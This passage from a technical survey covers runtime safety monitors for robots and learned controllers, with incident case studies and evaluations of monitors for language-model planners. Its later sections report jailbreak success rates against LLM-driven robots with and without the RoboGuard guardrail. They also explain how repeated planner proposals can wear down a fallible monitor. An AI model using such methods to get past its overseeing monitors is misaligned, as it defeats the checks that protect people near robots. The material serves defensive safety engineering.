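In reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error from rewards, researchers call such a component a shield. A shield may remove unsafe actions before the controller chooses, or correct the choice afterwards. According to Phan and colleagues, an early method built shields automatically from a temporal-logic requirement and a model of the system. It worked only for systems with a finite number of states and actions, so engineers would first have to divide a robot's continuous motion into a finite number of cases. Researchers now often use "shield" for filters and switching monitors as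 well. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares three methods: masking unsafe actions so the controller cannot choose them, projecting an unsafe action onto a nearby safe one, and replacing an unsafe action with a different, safe one.

### Controllers that come to depend on the monitor

A controller trained behind a shield may never encounter the consequences of a dangerous command, so it may not learn to stop issuing them. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 controllers on balancing and spacecraft docking tasks, with and without switching or filtering monitors, then tested them with the monitor on and off.

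In a two-dimensional docking task, controllers trained with one of the switching monitors succeeded in 92% of tests with it on and 34% with it off. A small penalty for each intervention during training narrowed the gap, to 73% and 46%. In three dimensions, controllers trained with the penalty did about equally well either way, at 89% and 92%. In the balancing task, controllers trained with the same monitor did not come to depend on it, even without the penalty. Dependence also varied with the random numbers used in training, so one successful training run is weak evidence that a training method avoids it.

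Phan and colleagues found a more extreme effect in their balancing task. When the shield replaced a dangerous command, they recorded the replacement as if the controller had chosen it. All the resulting controllers issued a dangerous command in every one of 1,000 tests, usually within the first 15 of 500 steps. When they instead recorded the dangerous command with a large penalty and ended the run safely, the controllers issued none. When Hamilton's team used no penalty, they kept the controller's own commands in the training data, which may explain why their balancing controllers did better.

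A controller can also be deliberately trained to depend on its monitor. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a controller chooses both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Controllers trained without a monitor needed 1.27 to 1.84 times as many control steps as those trained with one, which could wait longer because they could rely on the monitor to maintain a minimum level of safety.

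A controller's dependence on the monitor is harmless while the monitor works, but it makes a monitor failure much more serious. Suppose an independent controller issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one in 10,000 of these commands, so there is one accident in 10 million hours. If a dependent controller issues a dangerous command every hour, the same monitor allows one accident in 10,000 hours. Engineers should therefore also test the controller in simulation with the monitor off. In Hamilton's study, the most consistent method was to train without a monitor and penalise violations. Training this way is acceptable in simulation but not on a real robot.

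### Which method to choose

*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) tested switching and filtering on the same simulated spacecraft, with an aggressive primary controller that ignored speed limits. It reported each method's average computing time over 100 runs, relative to the fastest method.

| Method | Safe set computed in advance | Fallback simulated in every cycle |
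|---|---|---|
| Switching | 1.00 | 11.31 |
| Filtering | 3.25 | 13.33 |

Filtering took more than three times as long as switching when the safe set was known in advance, but only 18% longer when the monitor had to simulate the fallback. All four versions kept the spacecraft safe. Switching with a simulated fallback chattered, while both filters intervened smoothly. Dunlap and colleagues recommend switching when processing power is limited, and filtering for physical tests and real operation if the computer is fast enough.

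For training a controller, Hamilton and colleagues instead found switching with a precomputed safe set the most effective. They suggest that this is because it intervenes only at the last moment and leaves the controller more room to explore.

| | Switch | Alter | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Abrupt, and may chatter | Gradual | Depends on the controller's next choice |
| Computing cost | Lowest with a precomputed safe set | Higher, because of the optimisation | One check for each command considered |
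| What engineers must verify | The monitor, the switch and usually the fallback | The safe set, the optimisation program and any fallback | The monitor, and that a safe command always remains |
| Effect on the task | The fallback interrupts it | It continues with altered commands | It continues if the controller finds a useful alternative |

Switching is probably the easiest to verify, because its logic is simple and engineers can test a fixed manoeuvre thoroughly. The first version of the ASTM standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft was based on the Simplex architecture, and Hobbs and colleagues report that the second version allowed for filters.

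A robot can also combine the methods. Dunlap and colleagues propose an unlatched filter or switch for ordinary corrections, and a latched fallback for faults or for when an operator wants to pause and investigate. A warehouse rover could use a filter to slow down smoothly near shelves, and a latched stop if the filter finds no solution or a sensor fails. The rover would then stay stopped until a person has found the cause.

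## Building and testing a monitor that does not fail with the controller

A monitor protects a robot only if it still works when the primary controller goes wrong. In a common-cause failure, one fault disables two components that should back each other up. For example, a dirty camera lens can hide a wall from both the primary controller and a monitor that uses the same camera.

The previous section described a controller that issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and a monitor that misses one in 10,000 of these commands, which gives one accident in 10 million hours. That figure assumes the two fail independently. If some faults disable both, the accident rate is

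λ × (β + (1 − β) × p),

where λ is the rate of dangerous commands, β is the share of them whose cause also disables the monitor, and p is the chance that the monitor misses one of the others. If β is only 1%, there is one accident in about 99,000 hours, which is a hundred times worse. Making the monitor ten times more reliable would then raise the figure only to 99,900 hours, whereas halving β would raise it to 196,000.

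### What has to be separate

| Shared part | How one fault can disable both | Why engineers often share it |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | A crash or an endless loop stops both programs | A second computer adds cost and weight and drains the battery |
| Power supply | A drop in voltage resets both | A second supply adds weight |
| Sensors | Dirt or glare hides an obstacle from both | Good sensors are expensive, and both need to know where obstacles are |
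| Sensor processing | A bad filter gives both the same wrong position | Writing it twice is costly, and the two versions may disagree |
| Software | A bug in a shared library or operating system affects both | Reusing code saves time |
| Design team | Both contain the same misunderstanding | Few companies have two teams who know the robot well |

A shared power supply is probably the easiest dependency to deal with, because spring-applied brakes stop a wheeled robot when the supply fails. Sensors and their processing are harder to separate. In the drone test by de Niz and colleagues, one desktop computer calculated the drone's position from the six cameras and sent it to the monitor. If that position had been wrong, the monitor could have approved a command that took the drone through the fence.

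A monitor usually needs less information than the primary controller, so some separation between the two is affordable. A delivery robot may need several cameras and a laser scanner to find its way, but a monitor that only has to stop the robot before it hits a wall can use its own cheap sonar.

Having a separate team write the monitor prevents fewer shared failures than one might expect. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program independently. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance, presumably because people find the same parts of a problem difficult.

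Commercial safety processors separate only some of these parts. Texas Instruments' Hercules chips run the same program on two processor cores and compare the results. One core runs slightly behind the other, so a brief electrical disturbance is unlikely to cause the same error in both, but a bug in the program will. NVIDIA's Orin chip, used as a main computer in robots, contains a "functional safety island", a group of small processors with their own power rail and clock. The island can keep running if the main processors crash, but damage to the whole chip would disable it too.

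### Three sensor units and one algorithm

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet near Learmonth in Western Australia when its flight control computers suddenly pushed the nose down. The aircraft had three separate units that measured, among other things, its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), two of the units worked normally throughout the flight, while the third sent out brief false values, or spikes, and marked many of them as valid.

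The flight control computers compared all three angles and normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If either differed significantly from the other readings, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike, but not for several spikes 1.2 seconds apart, because the next could arrive just as the computers stopped using the stored value.

The command to pitch down lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

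The sensor units were separate, but a single algorithm combined their readings, so one faulty unit could override two good ones. A robot has the same weakness if it merges data from a laser scanner, a camera and its wheels into one position and the monitor relies on that position. Taking the middle of three readings would protect against spikes from one unit, whatever their timing. For example, the middle of 2, 2 and 50 degrees is 2. But it fails if two sensors freeze at the same wrong value, so the monitor should also check whether the readings still change as the robot moves.

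Peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations in 1991 and 1992 had all missed the flaw. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm. In over 28 million flight hours, the accident was the only known case of the flaw affecting an aircraft's flight path. This type of sensor unit had produced such spikes only three times in over 128 million hours of operation, but two of those cases, in 2006 and 2008, involved the same unit. That unit had worked normally after being switched off and on again. Average failure rates can therefore understate the risk from a particular unit, and a successful restart is weak evidence that a robot's sensor is sound.

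### The only route to the motors

Under the no-bypass rule, the primary controller can reach the motors only through the monitor. AdaCore's demonstration rover has a suitable place for such a monitor because its software controls the hardware through a single layer of code. A monitor in that layer would cover both the autonomous and remote-control modes.

Many robots have a shared internal network on which any component can send a motor command, so a diagnostic tool or a forgotten test program can bypass the monitor. To prevent this, designers can wire the motor controllers to the monitor alone, or have them reject any command without a cryptographic code that only the monitor can produce.

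To check that no component can bypass the monitor, engineers can switch the monitor off and send motor commands from every other component. The motors should not move. They should also need a new enable signal from the monitor in every control cycle, so that the robot stops if the monitor crashes.

### A test car with its automatic braking switched off

A monitor also needs priority over the primary controller when their commands conflict. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a Volvo, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The Volvo's automatic emergency braking system was close to an independent monitor, because it had its own sensors and came from a different company than the self-driving software. But the system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

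The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives two reasons. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals. The car's brake module had not been designed to choose between braking commands from two systems.

Uber's own software held back from braking too.

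| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The classification keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each change discards the record of her movement |
| 1.2 s | The software predicts a collision and starts a one-second pause, during which it suppresses braking |
| 0.2 s | The pause ends, and the software sounds an alarm and begins a gradual slowdown |
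| 0.02 s | The operator starts to steer |
| 0 s | The car hits the woman at 39 mph |

Uber had introduced the pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After the pause, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could prevent the collision. It would not brake that hard just to make the impact less severe.

The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 m from the woman when the pause began. By a rough calculation, removing the pause would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, even if the car had braked as hard as it was allowed to. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its permitted maximum of 7 m/s². With the looser limit that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 24 mph.

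Volvo simulated how its own system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system was meant to protect pedestrians, so the real results might have been worse.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. It also found that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection.

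When Uber resumed testing nine months later, Volvo's system stayed on. Uber had moved its radars to another frequency, and the two companies had agreed when each system's braking command would take priority. Uber had also removed the pause, and reported no increase in false alarms at its new top speed of 25 mph.

### Producing the monitor's code

Engineers can write a monitor by hand, but generating it from its specification avoids mistakes in translating the limits into code. NASA's Copilot takes limits written as short formulas over streams of sensor values and generates a C program. The program uses a fixed amount of memory and takes a fixed number of steps per check, so engineers can calculate in advance the longest time a check can take.

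R2U2, another tool that began at NASA, checks temporal-logic formulas with time limits, such as "the arm stops within two seconds of the command". It can run as software or on a reconfigurable chip beside the main processor. In 2020, a team led from Iowa State University reported running it on Robonaut 2, a NASA humanoid built for the International Space Station. The robot had been freezing in place because its software could not tell different knee-joint faults apart, and each time it had to wait for ground staff to find the cause. The original R2U2 needed more computing resources than the robot could spare, so the team redesigned it. The new version identified the knee faults in real time without false alarms.

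With SPARK, engineers write the monitor themselves and then prove properties of the code. At what AdaCore calls the silver level, the proof rules out run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, that could crash the monitor. At the gold level, it also shows that the program meets a particular requirement. The prover uses only facts it has been given or can derive. In the rover's program, the prover could show that the left motor's power was zero after a command to set it to zero, but not that the power was still zero after a command to the right motor, so AdaCore had to state explicitly that a command to one motor leaves the other unchanged. The functions AdaCore added to express the safety requirement are used only in the proof and add no work for the rover's processor.

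A monitor that runs during operation uses processor time. On the eight outdoor drones described earlier, the collision check took at most 5.3 milliseconds every half second, or about 1% of the interval.

If the monitor shares a processor with other programs, the operating system has to guarantee it enough time. De Niz and colleagues give each program a time budget for every cycle. The operating system pauses any program that uses up its budget, so an endless loop in one cannot delay the rest. The paused program still misses its deadline, so the researchers reserve part of its budget for the verified code that makes the drone hover. If the program finishes later, its command will be based on old sensor readings, so engineers have to decide beforehand whether to discard it.

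A rule by Liu and Layland gives a quick check of whether programs sharing a processor will finish on time. If programs with shorter cycles have higher priority, and all the programs together never need more than 69% of the processor's time, each will finish before its next cycle begins. Suppose the primary controller needs up to 40 milliseconds in every 100, the monitor 5 in every 50, and the emergency code 1 in every 100. The total is 51%, so the rule guarantees that all three will finish on time. If the monitor sometimes needs 15 milliseconds, the total rises to 71% and the rule no longer guarantees this.

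### Injecting faults

Engineers test a monitor by causing faults on purpose, usually in simulation first. AdaCore's hardware layer also helps here, because a simulator can replace the real sensors and motors without any change to the rest of the program. For a rover, the tests might include the following.

| Injected fault | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The distance reading freezes at 5 m | The rover stops once the reading is too old |
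| One of three sensors sends spikes at varying intervals | The monitor ignores the spikes |
| The classification of an approaching person keeps changing | The monitor keeps tracking the person and stops the rover in time |
| The primary controller gets stuck in a loop | A safe command reaches the motors before the deadline |
| The primary controller always commands full speed | The rover stops before the wall |
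| The monitor loses power | The brakes engage |

The spikes have to come at varying intervals because some flaws depend on timing. Suppose a filter like the one on the A330 fails only if two spikes are between 1.15 and 1.25 seconds apart. If the tests use random intervals of up to 10 seconds, each pair of spikes has a 1% chance of exposing the flaw, and 300 pairs have a 95% chance. A simulator could run these in under an hour, whereas the real flaw took millions of flight hours to cause an accident. But somebody has to think of injecting repeated spikes, which the ATSB found the designers had not fully considered.

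Three measurements matter most: the share of dangerous situations in which the monitor fails to act, the number of nuisance trips, and the time the robot takes to reach its safe state. The longest time measured is more useful than the average. The rover in the earlier calculation should stop within 1.9 seconds of the last check before the danger arises. If it takes 2.1 seconds in one test because the brakes respond late, it will travel up to 32 cm further than its trigger distance allows. A later section covers the further steps needed to estimate the probability of an accident from such results.

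Engineers have to count nuisance trips during normal work, because injecting faults reveals little about them. They can first run the monitor in shadow mode, where it records when it would have intervened but controls nothing. Somebody then reviews the recordings to decide which interventions would have been necessary.

### How many false alarms are too many

A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 288,000 checks in an eight-hour shift. If each check has a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering a needless stop, one robot will stop needlessly about three times per shift, and a fleet of 50 about 144 times. If real danger arises once in 100 shifts, there will be nearly 300 needless stops for every necessary one, and staff may start to ignore the monitor or switch it off. Limiting a robot to one needless stop in 100 shifts requires a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 29 million checks.

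The monitor could instead wait for two alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce needless stops to about one in 35,000 shifts. But a reflection or a dirty lens often lasts longer than a tenth of a second. If half of all false alarms continue into the next check, the monitor will still cause more than one needless stop per shift.

Waiting also uses up stopping distance. A rover moving at 1.5 m/s travels at least 15 cm during one extra check, which is easy to add to the trigger distance. The Uber car travelled nearly 19 m during its one-second pause. Reducing false alarms at their source would probably be better, for example with a second type of sensor or a more accurate forecast of the robot's path.

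### A monitor that pilots leave switched on

Avoiding nuisance trips was central to the design of the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The F-16 had previously received six different ground-warning systems. Some warned so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off, and no warning could help a pilot who had passed out. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Her team concluded that a new system had to be "nuisance free" and able to take control.

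*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance above recovering the aircraft, because the system can't save anyone if it is switched off. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. A system that could prevent all of these crashes would prevent fewer than that if 3% of the pilots at risk had turned it off.

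Test aircraft made more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in a 2010 project, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*. Engineers later adjusted the path predictions, recovery manoeuvres and height margins to protect more pilots with fewer nuisance trips. Pilots can override the system.

In the May 2016 rescue described earlier, warnings were not enough because the student was unconscious. Hobbs and colleagues recount that a recorded voice warned him about his altitude and then told him to pull up, while his instructor shouted "two recover" over the radio three times. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled up harder himself.

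Published counts of the aircraft saved differ slightly. AFRL's latest count is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Its earlier count, which included a save in July 2020, was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. AFRL's latest count and Lockheed Martin's are both undated.

Whether an intervention counts as a save is partly a matter of judgement. The system intervened on three F-22s between 2016 and 2021. According to The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022), the Air Force Safety Center considers all three to be saves, while Lockheed Martin is sure of only one. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* puts the total at 12 F-16s and three F-22s. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will begin fitting the system to two more types of aircraft.

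The record is good evidence that a simple monitor can protect a machine from a primary controller nobody can verify, in this case a human pilot, and that users will accept the monitor if it rarely interrupts them. However, its task is in some ways easier than that of a robot's monitor. The ground does not move, and the system gets the terrain's shape from a stored map and the aircraft's position partly from GPS. A pilot passing out affects neither source, whereas glare that blinds a robot's primary controller may also blind its monitor.

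Avoiding moving objects has been harder even for the F-16. AFRL and its partners developed a version that also prevents collisions between aircraft, and it performed well in flight tests in 2017. But it needs the aircraft to exchange their positions by radio. When AFRL reported on it, before further tests planned for 2022, no suitable data link was available for regular use. People on a pavement don't transmit their positions, so a robot's monitor has to detect them with sensors.

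## Monitoring learned perception and language-model planners

A robot on a pavement usually detects people with a camera and a neural network. If the network misses somebody, the monitor will leave that person out of its stopping-distance calculation, even if the calculation is otherwise correct. The calculations in earlier sections assumed a position with a known error. Engineers can measure that error for a sonar, but a neural network's error rate may change sharply from one street to the next.

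Other limits cannot be checked with a simple sensor. To enforce "do not hand a child a knife", a monitor has to recognise children, knives and the act of handing something over. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a report on a family of robot models, describes such commonsense constraints as innumerable. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which uses real injury reports and operating limits to test how well AI models understand these constraints. According to *ARC* (2026), every leading model in that test, including GPT-5, violated at least 30% of the constraints when it had to consider the robot's body, physics and images together, though newer models may do better.

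### When the planner can try again

A planner that uses a language model can propose another action whenever the monitor rejects one. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, show that each retry gives a fallible monitor another chance to approve an unsafe action. Suppose every action the planner proposes is unsafe, and each check has a 5% chance of approving it anyway. The monitor rejects ten proposals in a row with probability 0.95^10, or 60%, so the chance that it approves at least one is 40%. After 50 proposals, the chance is 92%. This can happen even if the planner isn't malicious, because such planners normally retry after a rejection.

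These figures assume that the errors are independent. The chance of approving an unsafe proposal after ten tries stays at 5% if the monitor makes the same error on every proposal, but rises to 50% if the errors never coincide. To keep that chance at or below 5% however the errors are related, a monitor could allow ten proposals per decision, approve each unsafe one with a probability of at most 0.5%, and start the fallback after the tenth rejection.

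### Certifying the whole set of actions

Wan and colleagues propose a more general remedy, which is to certify all the allowed actions at once. Before it considers any proposal, the monitor works out a set of actions it classifies as safe, and it then accepts only actions from that set. If, for example, the set has a 1% chance of containing any unsafe action, a planner can get an unsafe action approved at most 1% of the time, even if it knows the robot's exact position and looks for the worst action in the set. The researchers prove that the worst possible planner reaches this limit, so no weaker condition gives the same guarantee for every planner.

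The monitor considers every state the robot could be in, given its measurements, and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. For example, if a rover's sensor measures 2 m to a wall with an error of up to 0.1 m, the wall could be as close as 1.9 m. If the rover brakes at 1 m/s² without delay, it can stop within that distance from any speed up to 1.94 m/s. The monitor rejects every higher speed, however many the planner proposes. It can approve an unsafe speed only if the measurement is off by more than 0.1 m and the wall is closer than 1.9 m.

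The risk still adds up over time. If the set has a one-in-a-million chance of containing an unsafe action at each check, and the monitor checks ten times a second for eight hours, the theorem only guarantees that the chance of a violation is below 29%. It is better to use an error range that has, say, a 99.9% probability of holding for the whole shift, and to derive the allowed set from it by a fixed calculation. The chance of a violation during the shift is then at most 0.1%, plus any risk left in the design. The range must cover all the measured quantities together. If a robot has 13 independent measurements, each with its own 95% range, all 13 hold at once only 51% of the time.

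The guarantee depends on the no-bypass rule and on a pre-deployment argument that the robot will stay within its limits as long as it carries out only safe actions or the fallback. It covers a single monitor between the planner and the motors, so a robot with several monitors on separate channels needs a new analysis. Wan and colleagues do not explain how to find the safe actions, and their paper is purely theoretical.

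The error range must also hold whatever the planner does. This condition is hard to meet for a neural network that processes camera images, because the planner can steer the robot into low sunlight or a dense crowd, where the network may make more mistakes than it did when engineers measured its error.

### What a monitor cannot tell apart

Wan and colleagues also prove a limit for every monitor with imperfect sensors. It applies when two situations look similar but call for different decisions, such as an adult asking for a knife and a child asking for one. The limit is

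ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1.

- ᾱ (alpha-bar) is the highest permitted chance that the monitor's allowed set contains an unsafe action in the dangerous situation.
- β is the highest permitted chance that the monitor withholds the useful action in the harmless situation.
- δ measures how different the two situations look to the monitor. It is 0 if the observations are the same in both and 1 if they always reveal which is which.

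Suppose the person is standing behind a counter and the camera shows little more than a hand, so δ is only 0.1. If the monitor may approve at most 1% of knife handovers to children, β must be at least 1 − 0.01 − 0.1 = 0.89, so the robot will refuse to hand the knife to at least 89% of adults.

Whatever rule the monitor uses, its approval rates in the two situations can differ by at most δ. If δ is 0.1 and the monitor approves 1% of requests from children, it can approve at most 11% of requests from adults. To approve 95% of requests from adults while still approving only 1% from children, it would need a δ of at least 0.94, which probably requires a clear view of the person.

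Taking more images helps only if they contain relevant information. For one common model of sensor noise, the upper bound on δ grows with the square root of the number of measurements. If no measurement can distinguish the two situations, δ stays at zero.

No approval rule can make up for information that the monitor does not have, but a robot with imperfect sensors can still be safe. Its operator can prevent the dangerous situation by keeping children out of the kitchen. The robot can also choose an action that is safe whether or not a child is present, such as putting the knife on a shelf too high for a child to reach, or it can use its fallback.

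### Checking a language model's plan

A language-model planner turns an instruction into a list of steps, as in the AI-planned Mars drives covered in a later section. A monitor can check this list before the robot moves. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a monitor that does this in two stages.

The designer writes general rules in English, such as not harming anyone and staying out of hazardous areas. A second language model receives these rules, the robot's list of commands and a map of the scene, which records regions, objects and the connections between them. It reasons step by step and turns the rules into temporal-logic formulas for that scene, such as □ not goto(construction area). This model never receives the user's instruction, so a malicious user cannot manipulate it directly. An ordinary program then checks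 the plan against the formulas. If the plan violates any of them, the program replaces the plan with one that satisfies them all.

The researchers tested RoboGuard mainly against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model ignore its safety training. They tried seven kinds of harmful task, each worded ten ways, in each of three simulated environments.

| Request | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans with RoboGuard |
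|---|---|---|
| Harmful task, asked for directly | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Jailbreak from a fixed template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Automated jailbreak | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Automated jailbreak, with full access to RoboGuard's internal state | not tested | 5.2% |

On a real wheeled robot, the automated jailbreak succeeded with all 35 harmful requests when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on. The robot still completed all ten safe tasks.

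An attacker who could keep trying prompts against RoboGuard itself raised the rate only from 2.3% to 2.5%. Set-wise certification may partly explain this. RoboGuard writes its formulas from the rules and the map, without considering the proposed plan. The formulas therefore define all the allowed plans in advance, and proposing another plan does not give the attacker another chance at a lenient verdict.

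The second stage guarantees only that the plan satisfies the formulas, and the failures occurred when the language model wrote the wrong formulas. In some tests, the language model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. Successful attacks in the office-building tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8% when the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step, and to 25.7% when they also made its output more random.

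RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. In one test, the planner was told to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore, then added a formula protecting the person once they appeared on the map. If the camera had missed the person, RoboGuard would not have added that formula.

An independent comparison was less favourable to RoboGuard. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, tested six monitors in a household simulator with 300 unsafe instructions and five kinds of jailbreak. RoboGuard reduced the share of attempts that ended in harm from 47.7% to 23.9%, but did not intervene in 82% of attempts. These figures are hard to reconcile, because intervening in 18% of attempts can lower the rate of harm by at most 18 percentage points, and it fell by almost 24. Wang and colleagues credit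 RoboGuard's practice of asking for a new plan after a violation for the reduction, so they may have counted some replanned attempts as passing without intervention.

### Every route the plan permits

RoboGuard checks the steps in the plan, but the navigation software chooses the route for a step such as "go to the laboratory". If the only route crosses a construction site that the robot is forbidden to enter, the plan can still pass the check.

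*GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by expanding each step into the movements it could cause. The GARV program takes the map, the plan, the safety rule and a description of the routes the navigation software may choose. It follows every permitted route, tracking whether the rule has been broken, and either certifies the plan or produces a route that violates the rule. If the navigation software can be told which route to take, the program also looks for the shortest safe one.

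In 28 constructed cases, GARV exposed all 12 hidden hazards, accepted all 14 safe plans and rejected the two openly unsafe ones. The researchers also tried 14 cases with RoboGuard and the planner its developers had used. RoboGuard wrote the correct rule every time, but in two cases it accepted a plan whose only route led through the forbidden area. In five more cases, RoboGuard produced no verdict because it and the planner used different formats for the inspection command. A deployed monitor should treat such an error as a rejection.

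As with set-wise certification, a safety check has to cover every route the navigation software is free to choose, not only the one it is expected to take. In one test, the expected route was safe but another of the same length was not, so GARV did not certify the plan.

The researchers then placed a hazard on the shortest route in each of 30 generated maps and tested each map with three limits on detour length. GARV found a safe route in 72 of the 90 evaluations, and in the other 18 no safe route existed within the limit. A much simpler method, deleting the forbidden area from the map and searching for the shortest remaining route, did equally well in all 90. GARV is more useful for rules that depend on what the robot has already done, such as visiting a checkpoint before entering an area, but Das and colleagues tested these less thoroughly.

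The search took about 2 milliseconds on maps with 100 regions. All the tests ran offline on error-free maps that never changed. On a real robot, a corridor missing from the map could invalidate the certificate.

### Filtering a model that outputs movements

A vision-language-action model is a single network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, so there is no written plan to check. A monitor can still adjust those movements with a barrier filter of the kind described earlier, provided it has information about what to avoid.

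*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) describes such a filter for a robot arm. At the start of a task, a vision-language model names the object the arm should not touch. A second network finds the object in the camera images, and the program encloses it in an ellipsoid and tracks its movement. Five more ellipsoids enclose the gripper, wrist and forearm, and the filter keeps them away from the object.

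In simulation, the filter reduced the share of runs with a collision, defined as shifting the object by more than 1 mm, from 65.6% to 27.3%. The arm completed its task about as often with the filter (61.4% of runs) as without it (62.9%). A real arm touched the object in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

Agarwal and Raghunathan also measured how much protection was lost to imperfect perception, using an object that moved 30 cm during the run.

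| What the filter knew about the object | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| No filter | 46.0% |
| Estimated shape, position fixed at the start | 30.3% |
| Estimated shape and movement, as deployed | 22.4% |
| Estimated shape, exact movement | 20.2% |
| Exact shape and movement | 18.4% |

Perception errors account for only 4 of the 22.4 percentage points, so better cameras alone would not make the arm safe. The filter leaves the elbow and upper arm unguarded and only approximates how the arm's links will move. When it finds no safe correction, it executes the model's original command instead of a fallback, which leaves the robot unprotected when it most needs protection.

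The averages also hide 6 runs, out of 624, in which the naming model gave a plausible but wrong name and the filter protected a different object.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and failing tasks

A neural network gives an answer for any image, even one unlike anything in its training data, so many monitors check whether the input is familiar. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) does this by measuring how far the network's internal values lie from their average on the training data. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the values normally vary and how they vary together. A second check tests whether successive movement plans agree where they overlap. Neither check needs recordings of failures.

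An unfamiliar input, such as a new mug on the table, may be harmless, while a familiar-looking kitchen may contain a badly placed knife. A safety filter can also create unfamiliar inputs. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) notes that a filter's corrections can push a model away from the behaviour in its training demonstrations, where the model may be less reliable.

Another approach is to train a monitor on recordings of successful and failed runs. The monitor in *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines two networks. One estimates from the camera images whether the task is failing, and the other predicts the result of the next few movements before the robot makes them. The paper compares ReAP with earlier methods by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs that set off an alarm and the share of successful runs that did not. Guessing scores 0.5. The table gives the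 results for one robot model in simulation.

| Monitor | What it checks | Balanced accuracy | Average time of first alarm in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND | Unfamiliar inputs | 0.72 | 60% of the way through |
| FIPER | Unfamiliar inputs and uncertainty about the next movement | 0.81 | 81% |
| SAFE-MLP | The robot model's internal values | 0.69 | 64% |
| ReAP | Camera images and the predicted result of the next movements | 0.77 | 33% |

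The times count a missed failure as 100%. FIPER was the most accurate, but its alarms came so late that the robot would often have had little time to react. ReAP's balanced accuracy averaged 0.80 over four combinations of robot model and test.

That is probably too low for a monitor that stops the robot. If a robot succeeds at 95 of every 100 tasks, a monitor that detects 80% of failures and raises false alarms in 20% of successful runs will detect four of the five failures and raise 19 false alarms. Liu and colleagues also ran ReAP on a real robot, with similar accuracy, but they only recorded its alarms, which did not affect the robot.

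A failed task is also different from a dangerous one. Folding a cloth badly harms nobody, whereas Agarwal and Raghunathan's unfiltered arm often completed its task but knocked something on the way. A failure detector can tell a robot when to ask for help, but the robot still needs a limit on what it may touch.

### The case for learned monitors, and against

Many limits can only be monitored by a learned model, because nobody can write a formula over pixels that recognises a child, for example. Judging a proposed action may also be easier than producing a good one, and a monitor can concentrate on a few dangers. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues that robots need separate monitoring and intervention layers that also judge whether an action suits its context and what people intend. *Assessing Vision-Language Models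 for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) found in three case studies that general-purpose models could give warnings before unsafe events. The tests used recorded data, and the study leaves rare dangers to future work.

The objection to a learned monitor is that nobody can verify it either, so it brings back the problem that external enforcement was meant to avoid. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, use one model to check another's actions and say that this gives no absolute guarantee. They add that many of the checks in such systems are also learned and make mistakes. Zheng and colleagues would use large models as assistants rather than as the trusted core, with other components checking their output wherever possible.

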